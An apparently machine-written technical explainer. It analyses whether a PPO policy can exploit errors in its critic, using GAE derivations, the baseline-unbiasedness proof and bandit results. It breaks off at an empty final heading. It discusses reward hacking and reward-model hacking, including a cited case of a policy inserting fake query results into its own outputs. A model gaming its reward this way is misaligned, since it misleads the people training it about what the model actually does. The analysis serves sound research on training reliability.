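# Can a PPO policy exploit its critic's errors when the critic is only a baseline?

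## PPO, its critic and the claim that critics get hacked

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm. It trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result and making well-scored behaviour more likely. Schulman and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and it later became a common way to finish training large language models. PPO trains two models together. The policy, which here writes text, is the model people want to use. The critic, or value model, predicts how much reward the policy will still collect from a given point, and is not needed after training.

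A policy trained against a learned model often drifts towards whatever that model overrates. Researchers know this problem well from reward models, the networks that score responses. The critic is also a learned model, and PPO uses its predictions in every update, so a policy might be able to exploit its critic's errors in the same way. Published opinion is split, partly because PPO can use a critic in two ways. It can only subtract the critic's prediction from the observed reward, or it can also substitute the critic's predictions for part of that reward.

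### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, treat this in the usual way as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The action is the next token. The policy is the set of probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, given the state. The next state is always the current state with the chosen token added, so the transition involves no randomness. In the simplest arrangement, the reward is zero at every step except the last, when the whole response receives a single score.

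That number can come from a rule, such as a check that the answer to a maths problem is right, or from a reward model that predicts which responses people prefer. The second route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps: train a language model that can follow questions, collect preference data for a reward model, then optimize the language model against the reward model's ratings. He adds that such a reward is at best a proxy for the real objective. (Many runs also subtract a penalty when the policy drifts from a reference model, which spreads small rewards over the tokens. The reasoning about critics is the same either way.)

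The return from a state is the total reward the policy receives from there to the end of the response. With one reward at the end, every state in a response has the same return. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy. One could estimate it by having the policy finish the response from $s$ many times and averaging the returns, but this takes a lot of compute. A critic $V_\phi(s)$ replaces those continuations with one prediction. In the standard design, the critic is a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve on this design. The critic error is the prediction minus the true value, $e(s) = V_\phi(s) - V^\pi(s)$.

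The advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than the policy's average from that state. Suppose the policy is halfway through a maths problem, and from there it reaches the correct answer 40 percent of the time. The next token can be *a* or *b*. The policy succeeds 20 percent of the time after *a* and 70 percent of the time after *b*. With a reward of one for a correct answer, *a* has an advantage of −0.2 and *b* has an advantage of 0.3, so training should make *b* more likely.

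### One round of PPO

In each round, the current policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, and the rule or reward model scores each finished response. The critic then predicts a value for every state in each response, and PPO combines these predictions with the rewards to compute an advantage estimate $\hat A_t$ for each token.

Then the policy changes. For each token PPO takes the ratio $\rho_t$ of its probability under the updated policy to its probability at sampling time, and raises the average of

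$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

PPO makes tokens with positive estimates more likely and tokens with negative estimates less likely. Once a token's probability has moved in that direction by more than a small fraction $\epsilon$, the clip stops further movement from increasing the objective.

PPO updates the critic last, moving its predictions towards the observed returns (or a blend of returns and its own later predictions) by reducing the squared difference. The order matters because a value function is specific to one policy, so the critic is slightly out of date as soon as the policy changes. To reduce this lag, *S3AC* (2026), an actor-critic method for reasoning models, gives the critic five times the policy's learning rate and trains it for two passes over each batch, compared with one for the policy.

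Some algorithms do not use a critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward in place of PPO's value model (*Multi-Reward Hacking*, 2026). Every token in a response then gets the same credit. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), critic-free methods like this have become the default for language models.

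### What lambda does

PPO normally computes its advantage estimates by generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ marks the end of the response, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later reward that language-model training usually sets close to one. If we set $\gamma$ to exactly one and count the critic's prediction after the final token as zero, $\delta_t$ is the change in the critic's prediction when a token arrives, plus any reward that comes with that token. If the prediction goes from 0.4 to 0.7, the change is 0.3.

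Lambda, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much the later jumps count towards a token's credit. When lambda is 0, only the token's own jump counts, so the critic alone determines the credit for every token but the last. Using the critic's prediction for a later state in place of the return observed from that state is called bootstrapping. When lambda is 1, every jump from the token to the end of the response counts in full. The intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed return minus the critic's prediction for the state before the token. That prediction is then only a baseline, a number that PPO subtracts from the return and that does not depend on the action being judged.

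When lambda is between zero and one, the estimate mixes observed rewards with the critic's predictions, and it can depend mostly on the critic even when lambda is close to one. At 0.95, the final reward reaches a token 100 steps earlier with a weight of $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6 percent, so nearly all of the estimated return comes from the critic's predictions at later tokens.

*S3AC* is a current method that still uses bootstrapping. It trains the critic on full observed returns, with lambda of one, but computes the policy's advantages with length-adaptive GAE, where $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens and a constant $\alpha$. Lambda moves closer to one for longer responses, which keeps the observed return's minimum weight similar across lengths, but it stays below one. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes existing actor-critic methods for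 language models as using the critic only to reduce variance, whereas in soft actor-critic the policy learns directly through the critic. The contrast is fair, but the critic's role is limited to variance reduction only when lambda is one. Below that, the critic also supplies part of what the policy learns to increase.

### What would count as exploiting the critic

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the goal the reward stands for. *Multi-Reward Hacking* restates the standard formal definition, which is due to Skalse and colleagues. Let $J(\pi)$ and $J^*(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under a proxy reward $R$ and a true reward $R^*$. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with $J(\pi) < J(\pi')$ but $J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi')$, so that the policy with the higher proxy return has the lower true return.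 *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends this pattern to learned models of an environment, with two sets of transition rules in place of the two rewards.

The same reversal gives a strict test for critics, at the level of single actions instead of whole policies. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the true expected return after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\bar A(s,a)$ for the advantage estimate PPO would assign to that action on average, over all the ways the response might continue. The policy exploits its critic at $s$ if there are actions $a$ and $b$ with

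$$Q(s,a) \le Q(s,b) \quad\text{but}\quad \bar A(s,a) > \bar A(s,b).$$

The expected update favours an action whose true return is no higher than the alternative's, because the critic overrates what follows that action relative to what follows the alternative. A critic with no error ranks the actions correctly on average at any lambda, so only critic error can cause this reversal.

Suppose the critic in the maths problem is wrong in one place, predicting 0.9 instead of 0.2 after the bad token *a*. With lambda of zero, *a* gets an advantage estimate of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and *b* gets 0.3. Averaged over all samples, PPO then pushes the policy towards *a*, the token that usually ends in failure. With lambda of one, PPO uses the actual returns, which average 0.2 for *a* and 0.7 for *b*. It subtracts the same baseline from both, so *b* stays ahead whatever the baseline's value.

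Several other problems with critics fail this test. Noise is the mildest. An inaccurate baseline can make individual estimates vary more, which slows learning, but it does not push them in a consistent direction. Instability is a more serious problem. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) hypothesises that very large rewards increase the variance of returns, which makes the critic's regression harder, and that the resulting unstable advantage estimates cause overly aggressive policy updates. A run could fail this way without the critic systematically favouring any worse action.

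People most easily confuse exploiting the critic with reward-model hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, defines reward-model hacking as optimization that drives the policy towards responses with high predicted reward but without correspondingly high true utility. Repetitive or overly verbose answers are typical results. Even a perfect critic doesn't prevent this, because it is trained to predict the measured reward. If the reward model scores padded answers too highly, an accurate critic will predict those inflated scores.

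Hacking a reward model raises the measured reward, but exploiting a critic need not, because the critic's predictions are not part of that reward. So exploiting the critic is not, by itself, reward hacking. The claim that a bad critic *causes* reward hacking needs a further step, for instance that the critic's mistakes steer the policy towards responses whose reward also happens to be too high.

### Four claims

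Four claims about critics and hacking are in circulation, and authors have put them in print with very different degrees of commitment.

1. An inaccurate critic invites reward hacking.
2. Value estimates act as a baseline, so value modelling resists reward hacking.
3. Dropping the critic removes something the policy could exploit.
4. A critic is as hackable as a process reward model, a model that scores each step of a response.

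The most direct statement of claim 1 is in *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses GRPO to train a small language model to answer questions by querying a database of facts. When the researchers switched to PPO with a learned critic, accuracy dropped sharply and the policy began writing fake query results into its own responses. The paper calls this reward hacking and says in a caption that the critic "cannot distinguish" the fake information from real data. No experiment in the paper isolates this explanation. For the PPO run, the researchers also switched off a set of per-turn rewards and used a software library's default settings, without stating lambda.

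Pan and colleagues come close to making the same claim. Their survey's chapter on reward hacking lists PPO's biased value estimates under "credit assignment bias", but the survey describes no policy that benefited from them.

Shan and colleagues make claim 2 in passing while comparing value models with process reward models. They write that value estimates "function as baseline and don't change the optimized objective in expectation", and conclude that value modelling resists reward hacking and tolerates imperfect models. Of the four claims, only this one comes with a reason. But the reason concerns baselines, and the GAE formula in the same paper leaves lambda open, so the critic may also bootstrap. The argument as stated does not apply to a critic that does.

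Support for claim 3 is less direct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, lists the critic's drift and "all of its failure modes" among the things GRPO removes, leaving "one fewer model to keep honest". That phrase suggests that a critic could be fooled, but the passage never mentions exploitation. In their chapter on reward hacking, Pan and colleagues cite VinePPO, which replaces the value network with averages over sampled continuations, as a remedy. This also implies claim 3 rather than stating it outright. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) argues more explicitly for dropping the critic, but its reason is noise, since the variance of the real reward is often lower than the error variance of a learned predictor. Claim 3 also doesn't mean that removing the critic ends reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues define reward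 hacking without reference to a critic, and *Multi-Reward Hacking* uses their definition to study hacking under GRPO.

The half of claim 4 about process reward models has good support. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates them as easier to hack than rewards for the final outcome, especially through length and verbosity. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example in which the process reward model is a learned Q-function, which predicts the return after a given action and so is closely related to a critic. With a Q-function trained on 10,000 sampled attempts, the process reward kept rising on validation data while the success rate peaked and then fell.

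Neither work makes this claim about a PPO critic, so the other half of claim 4 rests on the critic's resemblance to a process reward model. Shan and colleagues reject that resemblance outright. They call process reward models highly susceptible to hacking and prefer value models for that reason. The two differ mostly in their role in training. A process reward model's scores add up to the objective, so training reinforces a policy for inflating them. A critic is refit to fresh returns every round, and when lambda is one, PPO only subtracts its prediction from the return. When lambda is lower, the critic's predictions at later tokens add to a token's estimated advantage, which makes the resemblance harder to dismiss.

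## The proof that a baseline cannot bias the expected update

Shan and colleagues are right that a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged. The proof takes four lines and makes no assumption about the critic's accuracy, so it holds for a badly trained critic and even for one built to mislead the policy. It requires lambda to equal one, along with a few other conditions that are easy to break by accident.

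### The later predictions cancel

Take a response of $T$ tokens, where the policy chooses token $a_t$ in state $s_t$. As before, set $\gamma$ to one and count the critic's prediction after the final token as zero. With lambda at one, GAE adds up every jump from token $t$ to the end:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \big(r_k + V_\phi(s_{k+1}) - V_\phi(s_k)\big).$$

The prediction for $s_{t+1}$ appears twice in this sum, with a plus sign in the jump at token $t$ and with a minus sign in the jump at the next token. Every later prediction cancels in the same way, so only the rewards and the prediction for $s_t$ remain:

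$$\hat A_t = G_t - V_\phi(s_t), \qquad G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} r_k.$$

Suppose three tokens remain, the critic predicts 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1 before the first, second and third, and the response receives a reward of 1 at the end. The jumps from each value to the next are 0.5, −0.8 and 0.9, which add up to 0.6, the reward minus the first prediction. If the critic had predicted 50 instead of 0.9, the jumps would be 49.6, −49.9 and 0.9, which still add up to 0.6.

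*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015), which gave GAE its name, derives the same formula another way. It defines a $k$-step estimate as the rewards from the next $k$ steps, plus the critic's prediction for the state after them, minus its prediction for the current state. GAE is a weighted average of these estimates over all $k$. Raising lambda moves weight to larger $k$. When lambda is one, all the weight is on the estimate that runs to the end of the response, where no rewards remain to be predicted.

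Schulman and colleagues interpret GAE as reward shaping, which adds the change in some function of the state to each step's reward. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that this kind of shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In GAE, the critic is that function. The policy earns a bonus when it enters a state the critic overrates and loses the same amount when it leaves. With lambda below one, GAE discounts the loss more than the bonus, so the two no longer cancel.

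### Why the baseline drops out of the average

The simplest policy-gradient method is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. For each sampled token it computes the score

$$u_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

which is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make that token more likely. It multiplies the score by the return and averages over samples, and this average estimates the gradient of the expected return. At the start of a PPO update, when every probability ratio is still one, PPO's objective has a gradient of the same form, with $\hat A_t$ as the multiplier. (Clipping and repeated passes over the same batch complicate this from the second step on.) With a baseline, the multiplier is $G_t - b(s_t)$. So the baseline is harmless on average if $b(s_t)\,u_t$ averages to zero.

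Fix a state $s$. The policy draws the token, while $b(s)$ stays the same whichever token it draws. The steps are the ones Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, use to show that rewards from before a token can be left out of its update:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]
&= b(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \\
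&= b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \\
&= b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \\
&= b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line writes the average as a sum over the vocabulary. In the second, the probability in front cancels because the gradient of a log probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. The third moves the gradient outside the sum. The last holds because the probabilities add up to one for any setting of the parameters, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

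A token can only gain probability at the expense of other tokens, so pushing all of them equally moves none of them. Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the baseline is too high by 1. PPO then adds an extra downward push to every token it samples. The size of each push depends on the token's score, measured here on the gap between the two tokens' logits (the raw numbers that the model turns into probabilities). The likely token's score has size 0.1, and the rare token's has size 0.9 in the opposite direction. Since PPO samples the likely token nine times as often, the extra pushes average exactly zero.

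Since the baseline term averages to zero at each state separately, it also averages to zero over whole responses, even if the baseline is far too high at some states and far too low at others. The critic error contributes $e(s)$ times zero everywhere. Schulman and colleagues accordingly say that GAE with lambda of one introduces no bias "regardless of the accuracy of V", whereas with lambda of zero they need the critic to be exactly right. (They prove this for the discounted return. A discount $\gamma$ below one is itself a source of bias relative to the undiscounted return, and no critic can fix that.)

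This also settles the test for exploitation. With lambda at one, the average advantage estimate for action $a$ is

$$\bar A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V^\pi(s) - e(s).$$

The last two terms are the same for any two actions from the same state, so $\bar A(s,a) - \bar A(s,b) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$. The estimates therefore rank the actions in each state by their true expected return, whatever the critic's errors.

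The policy doesn't learn to steer towards states the critic overrates, because the prediction for a state only enters the update for the token chosen from that state. The advantage estimate for the token that led there is the return that followed it minus the prediction made before it. If the critic overrates the new state, the advantage estimate for every token the policy might choose there falls by the same amount, and the effect of that uniform shift on the update averages to zero.

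### What the error adds to the noise

Individual updates do change. For one token at state $s$, write $A = G - V^\pi(s)$ for the advantage estimate that an exact critic would give. With error $e$, the update is $(A - e)\,u$. Its variance is the average of its squared length minus the squared length of its average. The average doesn't depend on $e$, as we just saw, so only the first part matters. Multiplying it out gives

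$$\mathrm{Var}(e) = \mathrm{Var}(0) + e^2\,\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2 - 2e\,\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\|u\|^2\big].$$

The $e^2$ term always adds noise. It grows with the square of the error, so an error ten times as large adds a hundred times the variance. The last term can have either sign. It is nonzero when better-than-average tokens tend to have unusually large or small scores, and then a small error in the right direction slightly reduces the noise. So the true value is not quite the least noisy baseline. That baseline is

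$$b^*(s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[G\,\|u\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2},$$

an average of the return that gives more weight to samples with large scores. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, derive it and credit earlier work, including a 2004 analysis of variance reduction by Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter. The variance is a parabola in the baseline with its minimum at $b^*$, which means that two baselines at equal distances above and below $b^*$ are equally noisy.

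For whole responses, the $e^2$ terms simply add up over tokens, because the score at a later token averages to zero whatever came before it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, a method for training dialogue agents, give this sum as an approximation of what a mismatched baseline costs:

$$\Delta = \sum_m \mathbb{E}\big[\|u_m\|^2\,(V^\pi(s_m) - b_m)^2\big],$$

with one term for each turn of the conversation. Their formula leaves out the mixed term. They use it to argue against GRPO, whose baseline is the same for every conversation at a given turn, although one conversation may be close to a deal by then and another may be falling apart. The longer the conversations, the more such mismatches add up.

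More samples reduce this cost. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, split the mean squared error of an estimated gradient into two parts,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g_B - g\|^2 = \|\text{bias}\|^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{B},$$

where $g$ is the true gradient, $\hat g_B$ is the estimate from a batch of $B$ responses, and the variance is that of a single response's estimate. In a pure baseline, critic error only enters the second part. Doubling the batch halves its contribution, while bias would stay the same at any batch size.

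### Two tokens and three baselines

Suppose the policy chooses between two equally likely tokens, a good one with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0. A single parameter sets the difference between their logits, and raising it makes the good token more likely. The score is 0.5 when the policy samples the good token and −0.5 when it samples the bad one. Each update is the score times (reward − baseline).

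| Baseline | Update after the good token | Update after the bad token | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | −2.0 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| −4 | 2.5 | −2.0 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

The true value of the state is 0.5, and with that baseline every sample gives the right update. A baseline of 5 is off by 4.5. When the policy samples the good token, PPO moves in the wrong direction by 2.0, and when it samples the bad one, PPO moves in the right direction by 2.5. The average is still 0.25. The variance formula gives $4.5^2 \times 0.25 = 5.06$, so the standard deviation is 2.25. PPO would need 81 samples to bring the standard deviation of the batch average down to 0.25, the size of the average update, whereas one sample is enough with the accurate baseline.

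An error in the reward, unlike one in the baseline, can change the average update. Suppose a reward model gives the good token 0.6 and the bad token 0.9, perhaps because the bad one leads to a longer answer. The average update is now −0.075 for all three baselines, so PPO trains the policy towards the bad token. The error is part of the return, and no baseline can remove it. Shan and colleagues say that value modelling resists reward hacking, but this argument supports their claim only for errors in the value model.

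### Conditions of the proof

The proof assumes that the baseline is the same whichever token is sampled. If the baseline depends on the token, it must stay inside the sum, and $\sum_a b(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is usually not zero. In the two-token example with the correct rewards, suppose the baseline is 2 when the policy samples the good token and 0 when it samples the bad one. The updates are −0.5 and 0, which average to −0.25, so training favours the bad token. Schulman and colleagues therefore let the baseline depend on any states and actions sampled before $a_t$, but not on $a_t$ itself. An ordinary critic meets this condition as long as PPO uses the critic's prediction from the text before the token.

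Training the critic can introduce the same dependence less visibly. Schulman and colleagues, who also update the critic last, note that updating it first would have added bias. In their extreme case, the critic overfits until every jump is zero, which makes the estimated policy gradient zero too. At lambda of one, a critic that has memorized the return of every sampled response has the same effect, because $G_t - V_\phi(s_t)$ is zero for every token. Such a critic never takes the current token as input, but its parameters now contain information about which token the policy drew. Language models are particularly exposed to this because nearly every state in a batch is unique after the first few tokens, so the critic has only one return to fit for each.

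GRPO's group mean has a mild version of the problem, because the average that GRPO subtracts from each response's reward includes that reward. Without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, this multiplies the expected update by $1 - 1/G$, where $G$ is the number of responses per prompt. The update gets shorter but keeps its direction, and Wang and colleagues point out that the correction shrinks as the group grows.

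The response also has to run to its end. Shen and colleagues note that the value after a true final state is zero, but that for a response cut off early, GAE uses the critic's prediction at the cut instead. The sum then telescopes to

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} r_k + V_\phi(s_T) - V_\phi(s_t).$$

When a response is cut off before it finishes, the critic's prediction at that point counts as part of the return, including its error, even though lambda is one. Scoring the unfinished response as if it were complete avoids this. That score may be inaccurate, but the error is then in the reward, not the critic.

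Some critics see information that the policy doesn't have, such as a reference solution to the maths problem. Wei and colleagues call these privileged critics and use them in their experiments. According to them, such a critic doesn't bias the expected update if the hidden information $z$ is independent of the current action, given the state. The proof then works with $b(s,z)$ in place of $b(s)$, because knowing $z$ doesn't change the probabilities with which the policy draws its next token. A reference solution written before training satisfies this condition. It can greatly help the critic predict the return, but it provides no information about the next token beyond what the state already provides. Information from later in the same response generally fails the condition. For example, seeing the response's final answer would give the critic evidence about which token the policy chose earlier.

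### Equal variance, different policies

Everything so far concerns one update, averaged over the samples the policy might have drawn. Training consists of thousands of updates, and each one changes the policy that draws the next samples. So the argument so far doesn't show that a bad baseline only makes training noisier.

Chung and colleagues tested this on bandits, problems with a single state where the agent picks one of several arms and immediately gets a reward. (The two-token example is a bandit with two arms.) They mostly used natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step according to how the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. For a policy like the ones here, drawing action $a$ changes its logit by

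$$\alpha\,\frac{r(a) - b}{\pi(a)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, and leaves the other logits alone.

To rule out noise as an explanation, they compared pairs of baselines at equal distances above and below $b^*$, which have the same variance. One experiment had three arms, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting policy put about 88 percent of its probability on the arm with reward 0 and less than 1 percent on the best arm. They ran each baseline 15 times. With the baseline half a point above $b^*$, every run found the best arm. With the baseline half a point below, some runs settled permanently on the 0.7 arm. So did some runs with $b^*$ itself, even though it is the least noisy baseline. With the true value as the baseline, every run found the best arm, though slowly. A repeat with 40 runs per baseline gave the same pattern.

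The two-token table shows why this happens. Baselines of 5 and −4 give updates with the same average and standard deviation. But −4 is below both rewards, so whichever token the policy samples looks better than expected, and PPO makes it more likely. The policy then samples that token more often, which makes it more likely still. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A baseline of 5 is above both rewards, so whichever token the policy samples becomes less likely. This can slow learning, but it keeps the policy sampling alternatives.

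They also proved that committal behaviour can be permanent. With two arms, rewards of 1 and 0, and any fixed negative baseline, natural policy gradient has a positive probability of drawing the wrong arm forever. Each draw of the wrong arm moves the parameter by at least a fixed amount, so the chance of drawing the right arm falls exponentially, fast enough that the policy may never draw it again. They tested a baseline of −1 with 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, and 5, 14 and 22 percent of the runs ended on the wrong arm, from the smallest step size to the largest.

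Their main theorem concerns the bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. Starting from equal probabilities, $b^*$ is about 0.57. This is below 0.7, so drawing the second-best arm raises that arm's probability, and the policy can get stuck there. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 gives noisier updates, but drawing the best arm raises its probability and drawing any other arm lowers that arm's probability. Every draw therefore favors the best arm, and the policy converges to it with probability one.

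Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, worked out how quickly a policy can commit to one action without risking never trying the others again. Suppose the policy has drawn the same action $t$ times in a row. If the total probability of all other actions shrinks faster than $1/t$, there is a positive chance that the policy never draws any of them again. If it shrinks no faster than $1/t$, the policy will eventually draw one of them. When all rewards are positive, natural policy gradient without a baseline makes this probability shrink exponentially, which is too fast. With the true value as the baseline, it shrinks no faster than $1/t$.

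The reason is that the true value catches up with the policy. Once the policy almost always picks one action, the value of the state is almost equal to that action's reward, so the action's advantage is close to zero and the updates nearly stop. For rewards between 0 and 1,

$$r(a) - \sum_{a'} \pi(a')\,r(a') \;\le\; 1 - \pi(a).$$

Mei and colleagues used this to prove that natural policy gradient with the true value as baseline, and a suitable step size, reaches the best action with probability one. Reduced variance can't explain this, because they showed that the variance grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic, with or without the baseline. Convergence can be slow, however. In one simulation with 20 arms and very noisy rewards, the policy started with 88 percent of its probability on an arm worth 0.95, while the best arm was worth 0.97. The policy took about eight million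 steps to move away from the worse arm.

Their proofs use exact values, and they leave learned baselines as an open question. But the argument suggests that persistent underestimation by the critic is a concern. If a critic keeps underrating a state by some amount $c$, the advantage estimate of the dominant action levels off at $c$ instead of going to zero. Natural policy gradient then keeps pushing that action up at full strength, whether or not it is the best one.

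It is unclear how far this applies to PPO, because PPO takes clipped steps along the ordinary gradient. (Its predecessor, trust region policy optimization, which Schulman and colleagues used for the GAE experiments, does follow the natural gradient.) With the ordinary gradient, the update to the logit of a sampled action is $\alpha\,(r(a) - b)\,(1 - \pi(a))$. The last factor shrinks as the policy commits to that action, which makes the updates smaller even when the baseline is wrong. Chung and colleagues accordingly proved that with two arms, ordinary policy gradient converges to the best arm in probability for any baseline. But convergence can be too slow to help much in practice, and they still saw runs stuck near the wrong arm when the baseline was negative.

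Their results were mixed in experiments with more than one state. In a grid of four rooms, where the best goal was in the furthest room, natural policy gradient with a baseline one point below $b^*$ got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. With higher baselines, the policy stayed more random and earned more reward. With the ordinary gradient in the same rooms, raising or lowering the baseline by a fixed amount made little difference. When the researchers scaled the change to the size of the updates, the policy again stayed more random with higher baselines, but it earned less reward. The researchers write that they don't fully understand the difference. A wrong baseline can change where training ends up, but whether a high or a low one does more damage depends on the task and the algorithm.

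### Committing too early is not exploitation

A bad baseline can leave a policy stuck on a worse action even though the expected update never favoured that action. This may look as if the policy has exploited its critic, but with a low baseline the policy commits to whichever action it happened to sample early on, and different samples might have led it to commit to another.

In the two-arm runs of Chung and colleagues, natural policy gradient changes the parameter by exactly $\alpha$ per step in expectation, towards the better arm, for any baseline and any current policy. This held at every step, even in the runs that ended on the wrong arm. The average over many runs moves steadily towards the better arm, while some individual runs move towards the wrong one and never return. Chung and colleagues describe this as converging to the optimal policy in expectation but not almost surely, meaning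 not with probability one.

They also proved that natural policy gradient converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline if a separate policy draws the samples and keeps every arm's probability from falling too quickly, and if the update corrects for the difference between the two policies. The failure therefore comes from the loop in which the policy's chance results determine what it samples next, and breaking that loop fixes it without making the baseline more accurate.

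Through this loop, a bad baseline can indirectly contribute to reward hacking. If the policy samples a hack early in training, a critic that underrates the state could help the policy converge on that hack before it finds anything better. But the critic would have the same effect on any response sampled early, and if the hack scores higher than a good answer, the cause is the reward.

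## How bootstrapping turns critic error into something the policy can gain from

When lambda is below one, the critic's later predictions no longer cancel, so a policy can gain from reaching states whose value the critic overestimates. The GAE formula gives the exact size of this gain, which can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two actions. Retraining the critic often eventually removes the gain.

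### The error formula

Write the critic's prediction as the true value plus the critic error, $V_\phi(s) = V^\pi(s) + e(s)$, and put this into the jump at token $t$:

$$\delta_t = \big[r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)\big] + \gamma e(s_{t+1}) - e(s_t).$$

The bracket is the jump that an exact critic would produce. GAE then adds up the jumps, giving the jump $l$ tokens later a weight of $(\gamma\lambda)^l$. Each later state's error enters this sum twice. The jump into the state adds the error, and the jump out of it subtracts the error with a slightly smaller weight. What remains is

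$$\hat A_t = \hat A_t^{\text{exact}} - e(s_t) + \gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, e(s_{t+1+l}),$$

where $\hat A_t^{\text{exact}}$ is the estimate from an exact critic and the sum runs over the later states of the response.

For any fixed lambda, $\hat A_t^{\text{exact}}$ averages to the true advantage, because an exact critic's later jumps average to zero. The term $-e(s_t)$ is the harmless baseline error. But the sum can be larger for one token than for another, because the chosen token affects which states come next. PPO treats the sum like any other part of the return, as if the policy earned a small extra reward for every overrated state it reached. This extra reward disappears if the critic is exact, or if lambda is one, since the factor $1-\lambda$ is then zero.

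From here on, set $\gamma$ to one. If the critic overrates the next $k$ states by the same amount $c$, the sum comes to

$$c\,(1-\lambda)(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{k-1}) = c\,(1-\lambda^k).$$

A critic error that lasts for many tokens enters the advantage almost in full, while an error at a single state has a weight of at most $1-\lambda$.

Even a uniform error can bias the policy. Suppose the critic overrates every state by 0.1, and two tokens have the same true return, but one leads to 10 more states before the end and the other to 50. With lambda at 0.95, the error adds 0.04 to the estimated return of the shorter continuation and 0.09 to that of the longer one, so PPO favours the longer one. If the critic underrates every state, PPO favours the shorter one. With lambda at one, this bias disappears.

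### How much of the return comes from the critic

When the only reward comes at the end, GAE estimates the return after a token as a weighted average of the observed reward and the critic's predictions at later states. If $k$ more states follow before the end, the reward has weight $\lambda^k$ and the predictions at those states share the remaining $1-\lambda^k$.

When lambda is 0.95, the observed reward's weight halves about every 14 tokens and falls to 0.006 over 100 tokens. When lambda is 0.99, it halves about every 69 tokens and falls to about 0.00004 over 1,000 tokens. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) warn in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that over such distances "systematic critic error can dominate the policy signal".

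Length-adaptive GAE sets lambda to $1 - 1/(\alpha T)$, which keeps the weight from shrinking toward zero as responses get longer. The weight is smallest at the first token, where it is close to $e^{-1/\alpha}$ for a long response. Wei and colleagues calculate this minimum as about 0.14 for an alpha of 0.5 and 0.51 for an alpha of 1.5. Qi and colleagues use an alpha of 0.4, which gives about 0.08. For an alpha of 0.1 the minimum is only 0.000045, and at 1,000 tokens this setting is the same as a fixed lambda of 0.99, since $1 - 1/(0.1 \times 1000) = 0.99$. So whether length-adaptive GAE protects against critic error depends mostly on alpha.

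Making lambda depend on response length can also bias the advantage estimates, even with an exact critic, because the length is unknown until the response ends and may be related to whether the response succeeds. Suppose a token leads half the time to a long success and half the time to a short failure. The long responses get a lambda closer to one, so the later rise in the critic's value on a success counts for more than the later drop on a failure. The token's average estimate is then too high. This bias comes from the weighting, so it isn't a case of the policy exploiting the critic.

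### A worse branch that wins

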